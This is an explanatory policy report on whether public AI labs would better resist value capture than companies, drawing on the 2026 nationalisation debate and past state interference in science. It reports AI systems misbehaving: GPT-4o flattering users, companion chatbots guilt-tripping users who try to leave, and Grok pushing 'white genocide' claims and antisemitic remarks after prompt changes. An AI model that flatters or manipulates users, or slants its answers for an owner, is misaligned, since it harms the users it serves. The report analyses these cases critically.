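# Would publicly funded AI labs be better protected than companies from pressure on their models' values?

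## What is value capture in AI, and what counts as a publicly funded lab?

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A developer building one decides many questions that have no neutral answer, such as which sources the model relies on, which requests it refuses, and how it describes a disputed election or a contested medical treatment. A model's values are the stable tendencies these decisions produce in how it judges, recommends, refuses and frames contested questions. The term does not imply that the model has or lacks beliefs or feelings.

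Private companies build nearly all of the most capable models, called frontier models. During 2026 a US senator, several academics and the Trump administration each floated some form of public ownership for them. Much of the debate was about money, but part of it was about values. Supporters argued that a publicly funded lab might shape its models to serve the public, because it wouldn't have a company's investors and customers to please. Opponents answered that it would try to please officials instead. Who is right depends a good deal on where outsiders could apply pressure while a model is being built, and on what sort of public body would build it.

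### Where values enter a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge collection. The engineers who assemble the collection decide which websites, books and languages to include, what to filter out, and how often each source recurs. A model trained mostly on one country's newspapers tends to reproduce that country's framing of events. Engineers can easily change the mix of sources, but the change affects the model only when the developer trains again. According to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, that takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. They add that developers make critical safety decisions during pretraining, before anyone starts correcting the model's behaviour.

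A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to, usually beginning with example answers. Employees, contractors or an older model write replies to sample questions, and the developer trains the new model to imitate them. Whoever writes the instructions for those writers decides whether a good reply to a question about abortion gives one view, gives several, or declines. This training uses a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does, and a team can redo the work in days.

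The developer then trains the model against a reward signal. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, such that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

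When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. The main model then generates answers, and training shifts it towards those that score highly, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. The formula encodes the preferences of whoever did the rating, under whatever guidelines they had, and has no term for truth or fairness. A manager who wants a softer line on some company or ministry can change the guidelines, collect new comparisons and run the stage again, which takes days or weeks.

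Many developers also keep a specification, a document that states how the model should behave. Some call it a constitution or a charter, and senior staff usually approve it. The document is easy to edit, but an edit changes the model only once the developer uses the new wording to write training examples or has another model grade answers against it. If the developer publishes the document, outsiders can compare its versions with each other and with the model's behaviour. They can't do this with unpublished instructions to raters.

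The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. It is a block of instructions that precedes every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Whoever operates the service writes it, so a ministry or a bank that runs a lab's model supplies its own. One employee can change it in minutes without retraining the model, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

An official or advertiser in a hurry will go for the system prompt or the rating guidelines, which can be changed quickly and with few people knowing, but such changes are also quick to undo. A slant in the pretraining text is much harder to introduce, but it may outlast the government or management that chose it, because every later version built on the same base model inherits it. The stages in between are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Developers often keep post-training closed even when they release a model's weights, as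 Tan and colleagues point out, so researchers can see what the model produces but cannot establish why.

### When influence becomes capture

Everyone who works on these stages influences the model, and most of that influence is harmless or beneficial. A pharmacist who corrects example answers about dosages, for instance, changes the model's tendencies in a way that helps its users. Value capture, by contrast, is lasting, privileged influence by an interested party over a model's values, at the expense of the people the model exists to serve. Economists use the term differently, for a firm keeping as revenue part of the value it creates. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture*, uses it for cases where simplified and usually numerical versions of a person's values, such as step counts or citation rates, come to dominate that person's reasoning.

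An advertiser secretly paying a lab to have its brand recommended is clearly value capture, but it is hard to say whether an elected government instructing its own lab is too.

On one view, a government that directs the values of a public lab's model is not capturing it. Voters chose the government, taxpayers pay for the lab, and a lab free to ignore both would leave the model's values to a few unelected engineers. Governments already set school curricula, and few people call that capture. On the opposite view, government direction can be capture because the government is a party to the arguments that the model has to describe. It has a record to defend and an election to win, so a minister who orders the model to call the minister's own policy a success is as self-interested as any advertiser. The people who use a public model also include those who voted against the government.

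Each view fits some instructions and not others, so it makes more sense to judge the instruction than the institution. Three questions mostly settle whether an instruction amounts to capture. Is the influence privileged, meaning that it comes through a channel that others with a stake in the answer lack? Is it hidden, or beyond challenge by courts, legislators, staff or the press? Does it work against the lab's stated purpose? A yes to the first is necessary but not sufficient, since any government that funds a lab has a privileged channel to it. A yes to either of the others is a warning. If all three answers are yes and the effect lasts, it is capture, whoever gave the order.

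Suppose a parliament passes a statute requiring the national lab's model to work in every official language and to refer questions about polling places to the electoral authority. The influence is privileged, but it is democratic control because anyone can read the statute, a later parliament can repeal it, and it serves the users. Now suppose a minister's adviser calls the lab's director and asks for a line in the system prompt that makes the model present the unemployment figures more favorably. This influence is also privileged, but the public can't see it or repeal it, and it serves the government rather than the users, so it is value capture. The same would be true if a large investor in a private company made the call.

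A published order falls between these cases. Suppose a government announces that its model will treat an unresolved scientific dispute as closed. The order is public, but if the lab's charter promises accurate information, the order defeats that promise. Whether this is capture depends on the second question, which is more about practice than written rules. It matters whether the lab's scientists can object without losing their jobs and whether a court would hear the case.

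One weakness of the test is that a government or company board that can rewrite the lab's stated purpose can pass the third question by doing so. A purpose that only a statute can change is therefore a stronger safeguard than one that a minister can revise by letter.

### Four kinds of public involvement

In this report, a public lab is an AI developer that depends mainly on public money. This definition doesn't specify who can give the lab orders, which matters more for a model's values than where the lab's money comes from.

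The head of a government-run lab reports to a minister, an agency chief or a president, who can send instructions about the model down the chain of command. A university lab may depend just as heavily on the state, through grants and public supercomputers, but academics choose the projects and hire the staff, so an official who wants a different model has to work through the funding or the university's leadership. Universities developed the Swiss model Apertus in this way. An arm's-length body is publicly funded, but the law keeps ministers or the president out of its daily decisions, as it does for many central banks and public broadcasters. Politicians usually keep some influence over such a body through its budget and the appointments to its board.

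Some projects don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Tan and colleagues list several in which volunteers or non-profit groups trained models on state-owned machines. BigScience, for example, built its model BLOOM on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and the non-profit LAION used German and Italian machines. In these projects, the state paid for much of the computing but didn't employ the people who chose the data.

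The fourth arrangement, a state shareholding in a company, does not make the company a public lab, because the company still depends on customers and private investors for money. The state's influence depends on the rights attached to its shares, and hardly at all on their number. The US government holds about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and is its largest shareholder, according to a discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It also holds a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which lets officials veto plant closures and certain other business decisions, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they would seek the same from AI companies. The shareholder can also be a state other than the one whose citizens use the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026)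 reports that MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, co-led an investment round in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

A government can also own shares in a company with almost no say in what it does. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes putting any state stake in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The stake's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would carry no special power to direct what a model produces. Under this design, a government could own a tenth of a company and have less influence over its model than a customer with a large contract.

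Public ownership may also exclude the models themselves. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* divides the industry into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. It argues for government capacity in several of these layers, along with utility-style regulation of private firms. A state that owns data centres and rents them out decides who can use them to train models, but it doesn't write the guidelines for rating those models' answers.

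Sitaraman and Pascal also want public systems to coexist with private ones, which distinguishes their plan from outright nationalisation. A lab that works beside companies is a "public option", like a public health insurer that competes with private ones. Its users can compare its answers with a commercial model's, and they can leave if they distrust it. If a public lab replaced the companies, users could do neither, and a single lab might also be easier to capture than several.

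### The nationalisation proposals of 2026

In a June 2026 *New York Times* article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argued that the models are built on humanity's collective writing and that a few billionaires now decide their future with "virtually no democratic input". The federal government would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the private owners, and would use them to block harmful decisions and push for better ones.

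The bill that followed on 18 June would partly separate control of the shares from the White House. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The plan therefore combines state shareholding with something like an arm's-length body. How much the commission would restrain the state as a shareholder depends on details such as whether a president could dismiss a commissioner. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law.

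The Trump administration was meanwhile discussing smaller stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported "very preliminary" conversations about a government stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and noted that ownership would give officials a vested interest in any decision to limit the release of a model. The stake under discussion was 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. Supporters presented it as a dividend for the public. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), saw it as a payment to avoid being attacked by the president. If Masnick is right, the stake would result from leverage the government already had.

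Others wanted more than half. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued for going beyond the senator's plan, and on 30 October *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The senator had by then turned to a bill to ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (Thierer and Thielman, 2026) argued that this bill contradicted the earlier fund, because a pause would shrink the profits the fund was supposed to share.

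The proposal most directly about values came from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator). In June, in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argued against relying on a state shareholding. They reasoned that a government that profits when AI companies grow will want to clear regulations out of their way, so the companies might capture the government. They pointed to Norway, where in their view the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. They preferred a public option that private models would have to match or beat.

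By August their position had changed, at least for the case where OpenAI and Anthropic failed financially. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed that the United States should then turn the two companies into public agencies. Research and product work would go to something like a national lab under congressional oversight, and the data centres would run like electricity or water utilities. The resulting models "could be aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits", would not be funded by advertising, and would be trained only on properly licensed data. Schneier and Sanders also mentioned milder options, such as returning the companies to non-profit status or turning them into university research centres. Nationalization is consistent with what they wrote in June, since a public agency would have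 no share price or profits to protect. But for these two labs it gives up the competitive check that made the public option attractive, so any competition would have to come from the surviving private companies.

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in early June that state ownership turns choices about model design and acceptable outputs into political choices and makes disfavoured groups or ideas easier to penalise. The objection covers both outright ownership of AI companies ("hard" nationalisation) and taking equity and a share of the proceeds ("soft"). In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that the designers of a government model must decide which sources to trust, which values to build in and which trade-offs to make. The relative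 weight of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* might then depend on who held power. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise warned that ownership would give future administrations a means of influencing tools that carry speech. Vikram Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, concluded more mildly that the state does better as referee than as main player.

This is a sound description of how models get their values. Somebody has to choose the sources and brief the raters, and in a government-run lab that person works for the government. But Thierer's evidence supports a different conclusion from his. One of his examples is the golden share in U.S. Steel, which the administration used to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. That shows officials using an ownership right for political ends, though over jobs rather than speech. His example about speech is the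 chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. The government needed no shares in these private companies to pressure them, and if the threat worked, private ownership gave them little protection.

Supporters and opponents of public labs also disagree about political oversight. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, ask that public models have "proper political oversight and public participation", while Thierer considers political oversight the hazard. Which side is right depends on what the overseers may control, and both are vague about this. Schneier and Sanders would have Congress supervise the lab but leave open who would draft the specification or instruct the raters. Thierer and Nighohossian assume that politicians would, and neither considers a law forbidding it. Kalash does propose such a rule for companies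 in which the state holds shares. Content and safety requirements would come only from general laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts, and never from the state acting as an owner.

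## Which commercial pressures act on a model's values, and would public funding remove them?

The case for public labs assumes that commerce distorts models. Schneier and Sanders point out that OpenAI and Anthropic each began with developers who feared what corporations like Google and Meta would do with AI, and argue that the same market incentives then co-opted both. "Market incentives" is a loose term that covers users who reward answers they like, advertisers who pay for attention, owners with political opinions and investors who want a return. These pressures reach a model in different ways, so a change of funder would remove some and barely change others.

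### Users' approval

The best-documented case involves flattery, because OpenAI published an account of how it happened. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April staff had noticed the problem. They edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

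A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the fault to the way the company had combined its reward signals. During reinforcement learning OpenAI scores each answer on several things at once, including whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each score determines what the model learns. With only two signals, the reward for an answer would be

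R = (1 − w) × r(main) + w × r(users)

where w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose a blunt, accurate review of somebody's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a gushing review scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) If w is zero, the blunt review earns the higher reward. Once w passes one third, the gushing review does, and training shifts the model towards it, although nobody at the company has decided that the model should flatter people.

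The April update added a signal of this kind, taken from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. Outsiders could not inspect the training to confirm this explanation, but it fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

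Training produced the flattery, but managers approved the release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, and the results of its automated behaviour tests were good. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh these impressions against the good results, and they chose to release the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics were good.

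OpenAI's account of this failure doesn't mention revenue, and there is no sign that an investor or advertiser asked for a more flattering model. It also wasn't value capture as this report defines it, because no interested party had ordered the change and it lasted only days. Still, a company that competes for users always has a commercial reason to trust evidence of what users like over a tester's unease.

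A public lab could easily make the same mistake. User ratings would be an easy way for it to find out whether people found its model useful, and a minister defending its budget would be glad to quote high satisfaction scores. If the lab then trained on those ratings, its model would learn to flatter users for the same reason. Public funding would remove the fear of losing subscribers, which might make it easier for a director to side with the testers. But the main protection is a test for sycophancy that can stop a release, and companies can adopt one as readily as public labs can.

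### Advertising and engagement

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, 2026). The more expensive tiers and those for businesses and schools had no ads. The company said that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. It repeated the claim about answers when it expanded the pilot. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, chief executive Sam Altman had already pledged on X not to accept money to influence answers.

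These promises deal with the most obvious abuse, such as a hotel chain paying the company to have the model recommend its hotels. Advertising can also affect a model when no advertiser asks for anything. A company that sells advertisements has a reason to avoid answers that advertisers would dislike, such as telling a user that last year's phone is good enough. It also earns more when people talk to the model for longer, so its managers may come to prefer updates that lengthen conversations. OpenAI has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But by its own account of the GPT-4o episode, it was already looking at "usage patterns", among other things, when it tested new versions on users, months before it sold any advertising.

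Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model's answers have stayed independent of commercial pressure. They could ask ChatGPT the same questions on a free account and on an expensive one and compare the products it recommends. That might expose a slant introduced through the free tier's system prompt. If the slant came from training and both tiers used the same model, the answers would match and the comparison would miss it.

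Companion services provide better evidence on engagement. They offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and their business depends on users coming back. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued one of them, Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed the product to make children dependent on it. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and those of several other families, so no court ruled on whether the design had caused the harm.

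*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), a Harvard Business School study, examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six companion apps, including Character.AI, tried to say goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with something like a guilt trip or a hint that the user was about to miss out. In experiments with American adults, similar replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying the conversation. One of the six apps, a wellbeing service called Flourish, showed none of this behaviour, so a companion chatbot can evidently do without it. The study can't establish whether the other developers trained their models to respond this way or whether the models learned it from human writing and nobody removed it.

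Advertising is the commercial pressure that public funding could most simply remove. Schneier and Sanders present its removal as one of the attractions of their plan, and a statute could forbid a public lab to sell advertisements. But the lab would need enough money to do without them. The public broadcasters in Ireland (RTÉ) and Canada (CBC) both carry commercials to supplement their state funding.

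Public funding would probably also weaken the incentive to hold users' attention. Every answer uses computing power, so longer conversations cost a lab on a fixed grant money, whereas a company selling advertisements hopes to earn it back. The incentive could return if the government judged the lab by its number of users, because its managers would then have much the same target as their commercial rivals, though with less money at stake.

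### The owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims. The next day xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person responsible, and no public evidence shows that Musk gave the order.

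The instruction was privileged, hidden, and contrary to the company's stated aim of seeking the truth, so it would have been value capture if it had lasted. Users noticed within hours because Grok applied it to everything. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by promising that no employee would be able to alter them without review. Publication proved useful in July. Musk had complained that Grok repeated what established news media said, and had promised to fix it. In early July new lines appeared in the public file, telling the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.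 xAI deleted posts and took out the line about political incorrectness, and anyone reading the file could see both the addition and the removal.

A few days later, the company apologised and gave a different explanation. It said a change in the code that fed instructions to the bot had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. It said this had also led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was answering. If that is right, anyone who relied on the public file would have missed the main cause.

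Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering when users asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the system prompt to do so. He guessed that the model had connected a request for its own opinion with its maker, xAI, and xAI with its owner, Musk. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt to require independent analysis. This suggests that an owner's opinions can affect a model's answers without anyone ordering it.

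Public funding would do least about pressure from an owner's opinions, since the minister in charge of a government-run lab has opinions too. Moving Grok's developers into a ministry, for example, would not by itself have made the prompt harder to edit. But the minister may be bound by laws on impartiality or freedom of information that do not apply to a private owner, and voters can remove the government. The record of these safeguards in other public bodies would indicate how much protection they offer.

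### Investors

Investors have changed how a leading lab is organised. In late 2024 OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no cap on investors' profits. According to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI's commercial arm become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the stock. This is good evidence that investors could set terms for the company's legal form, but it isn't direct evidence of whether they altered what ChatGPT says.

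OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, so the public can't read how it describes the relation between mission and profit to investors. The company said that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). An analyst quoted in the same article thought it had few sources of the capital it needed other than the stock market. By September, Sam Altman had ruled out a listing that year, and the reasons he gave included the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

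The foundation still has formal power over the company. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned investors that the foundation holds a special share giving it almost complete control over who sits on the board, along with sole authority over "safety and security decisions". On such decisions the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, a rule that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards as the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. But the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", as the Fortune piece points out. Directors deciding whether to release a flattering model would have to ignore the effect on profit if that counts as a safety decision, but not if it is an ordinary product decision.

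Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. As such, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't fix how much weight each should get. The purpose has also changed since the company's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) found referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A director couldn't tell from either version whether Claude should carry advertisements or how it should discuss abortion.

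Anthropic's ordinary shareholders will have no effective vote on Claude's values. A single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes, a trust chooses most of the board, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold stock without voting rights. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A fund manager who wanted Claude to be more flattering could not force the change through a shareholder vote.

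Managers still face financial pressure even if no shareholder can dismiss them. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It has also committed to about $750 billion of computing. Some of these contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate. This comparison overstates the burden, because revenue had grown by 45% in three months, but it shows how much the company depends on continued growth. Commitments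 this large give managers a reason to want a popular product.

The filing's admission that safety and profit might conflict doesn't show that they have, because lawyers list every conceivable danger in the section on risks, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. But a company selling shares also wants to look like a sound investment, and Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that Anthropic played down both the dangers of the technology and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. It did accept a cost in at least one case, when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now warns investors that the resulting dispute could drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*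 (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's duty to the public.

A fully public lab would have no private investors to satisfy, although a university lab that took company grants would face some of the same pressure. A public lab would still need to ask a finance ministry or legislature for capital. These funders may care less about profit, but they could well care about staying ahead of a rival country, and a lab racing for national prestige has the same reason to cut its testing short as one racing for customers.

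### What holds these pressures back

Competition can counter these pressures, because companies can profit from their rivals' lapses. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials saying that conversations with Claude would stay free of ads, which gave people who disliked OpenAI's plans a clear alternative. OpenAI still began testing ads the day after the game and later expanded the test, so competition gave users a choice without changing OpenAI's policy. Competition can also make the pressures worse, since a developer whose users enjoy flattery may lose them to a more flattering competitor. Schneier and Sanders argue that the best models already behave much alike. If so, switching helps a user who objects to a model's values less than it helps one who objects to ads.

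Business customers have more bargaining power. They pay enough that OpenAI keeps advertisements out of their accounts, and they can reduce their spending quickly. They use this power mostly to get what they need, such as accuracy and confidentiality, and may not care how a model describes a disputed election. Less than a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The deal had presumably been under negotiation for some time, but the posts did not stop it.

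Staff can object, and they often know of a problem before anyone else. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update were right, but managers overruled them. Employees have had much more power when they acted together. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board gave way. Many of them held equity whose value depended on the outcome. Anthropic's employees will receive stock with votes on certain limited matters, and on Mowshowitz's reading they and the founders can together overrule the trust that chooses most of the board. Employees who own shares in a lab are an uncertain check on its commercial interests. Staff at a public lab would have no shares to protect, although their salaries would depend on the government.

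The two best-known written specifications address several of these pressures. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, discourages sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about the user is. The constitution also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI under less commercial pressure.

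There is little evidence that such documents change anything. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but it didn't prevent the release because no test enforced that part of it. It was more useful afterwards, as a standard that the company and its critics agreed the model had failed, and OpenAI then added the missing test. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, which should give the text more influence than a policy statement, but measuring how much would require comparing models trained with and without a given passage. Both companies can also change their documents without anyone else's consent.

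## How have governments steered the science done in their own agencies?

A public lab would escape some of these commercial pressures, but it would depend on a government, and governments have a long record of managing scientists whose findings embarrass them. Political steering is officials' use of appointments, money, rules or threats to change what an institution studies, says or builds. Officials can stop work on a topic, so that nobody learns the answer. They can suppress a result, so that the public learns it late or never. Or they can alter a conclusion, so that the public receives a finding the scientists didn't reach. In an AI lab, the equivalents would be training a model to refuse a subject, managers withholding an unwelcome test result, and changing post-training in a way that reverses a model's answer.

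### Prescribed doctrine

The Soviet government chose one theory of heredity, declared it correct and punished biologists who taught another. The theory came from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Lysenko first became known for vernalization, which meant chilling seeds before sowing them in the hope of larger harvests. Specialists advised thorough testing, but in 1931 officials ordered farms to adopt the method at once. By 1935 it had proved laborious and had sometimes reduced germination, and Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

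According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), Lysenko appealed to the Soviet government largely because he promised fast results. The government had caused a crisis in agriculture by forcing peasants onto collective farms, and it wanted a quick remedy. Geneticists offered new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three.

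Geneticists went on teaching their subject and criticising Lysenko until 1948, but some were persecuted for it. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison. Even the Communist Party's head of science policy attacked Lysenko in April 1948, but he had to write a repentant letter after Lysenko complained to Stalin, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* recounts.

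The Soviet argument over genetics ended at a meeting of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's opening address. About 700 people attended, and only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing speech, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it" (Lysenko, 1948, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*). Three of the eight recanted immediately and four more did so later. The party expelled the last, Joseph Rapoport, who needed ten years to get back into science.

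Later that month the higher education minister ordered universities to dismiss anyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's school. That autumn 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs, and several thousand people were eventually dismissed or demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. The Academy of Sciences, a separate and more prestigious body, apologised for supporting geneticists and told its biologists "to reorganize their work radically", according to the resolution reprinted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948).

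These measures stopped work on a topic and also changed the conclusions scientists reported. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetics to breed a rust-resistant wheat, told the August meeting that the work rested on Lysenko's doctrine. Good breeding therefore continued in some places under a false description, and the proceedings would have misled readers about what worked.

The Soviet ban on genetics lasted about sixteen years, though it weakened before it ended. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and physics institutes soon began to house genetics laboratories. Genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after the party removed Lysenko's next patron, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1964.

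Physicists could offer shelter because the state needed them. Party ideologists had planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues attribute its cancellation to the military importance of nuclear research. A government has a strong reason to leave a science alone when wrong answers would soon deprive it of something it wants. This incentive would protect only some of what an AI model does. A ministry that uses a model to write software needs working software, but it doesn't need the model to describe the ministry's own record accurately.

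The Soviet case is a poor guide to what a democracy would do, because Stalin ruled by terror. Elected governments have used milder methods and have usually not interfered with the research itself.

### Control of publication and press contact

In December 2005, NASA press officials refused to let National Public Radio interview James Hansen, a climate scientist who ran one of the agency's institutes. One press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen did the interview. Fourteen senators later asked NASA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Investigators interviewed 59 witnesses and reviewed more than 10,000 pages.

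The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in news releases and media interviews. Climate-related releases fell 75%, from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while NASA's total releases fell only 7%. The office held at least one release until after the 2004 presidential election. Its senior officials, who were political appointees, said scientists' drafts were too technical and needed heavy editing. The investigators found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive, but couldn't trace the editing of individual releases because the office had kept so few records.

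The investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered any of this. A few appointees seem to have acted on their own idea of what the administration wanted. One employee recalled being told that the job was to make the president look good. A minister's promise never to instruct a public lab therefore protects the lab less than it seems to if the minister also appoints the people who run it.

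The research continued, and scientists published in journals and spoke at conferences throughout. Hansen suspected that budget cuts were punishment, but the investigators found no credible evidence of that, and spending at his institute rose from $7.5 million in the 2003 financial year to $11.8 million in 2006. The interference lasted about eighteen months, until congressional staff and reporters alerted senior managers to it. NASA published a new media policy in March 2006. When the inspector general's report came out two years later, the agency's administrator said he had full confidence in the head of the press office, according to SpaceNews.

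NASA's scientists had a second way to reach an audience, which limited the damage. A public AI lab might not have one, because its model's answers go straight to the public. An official who controlled those answers would control both the findings and how they were presented to the public.

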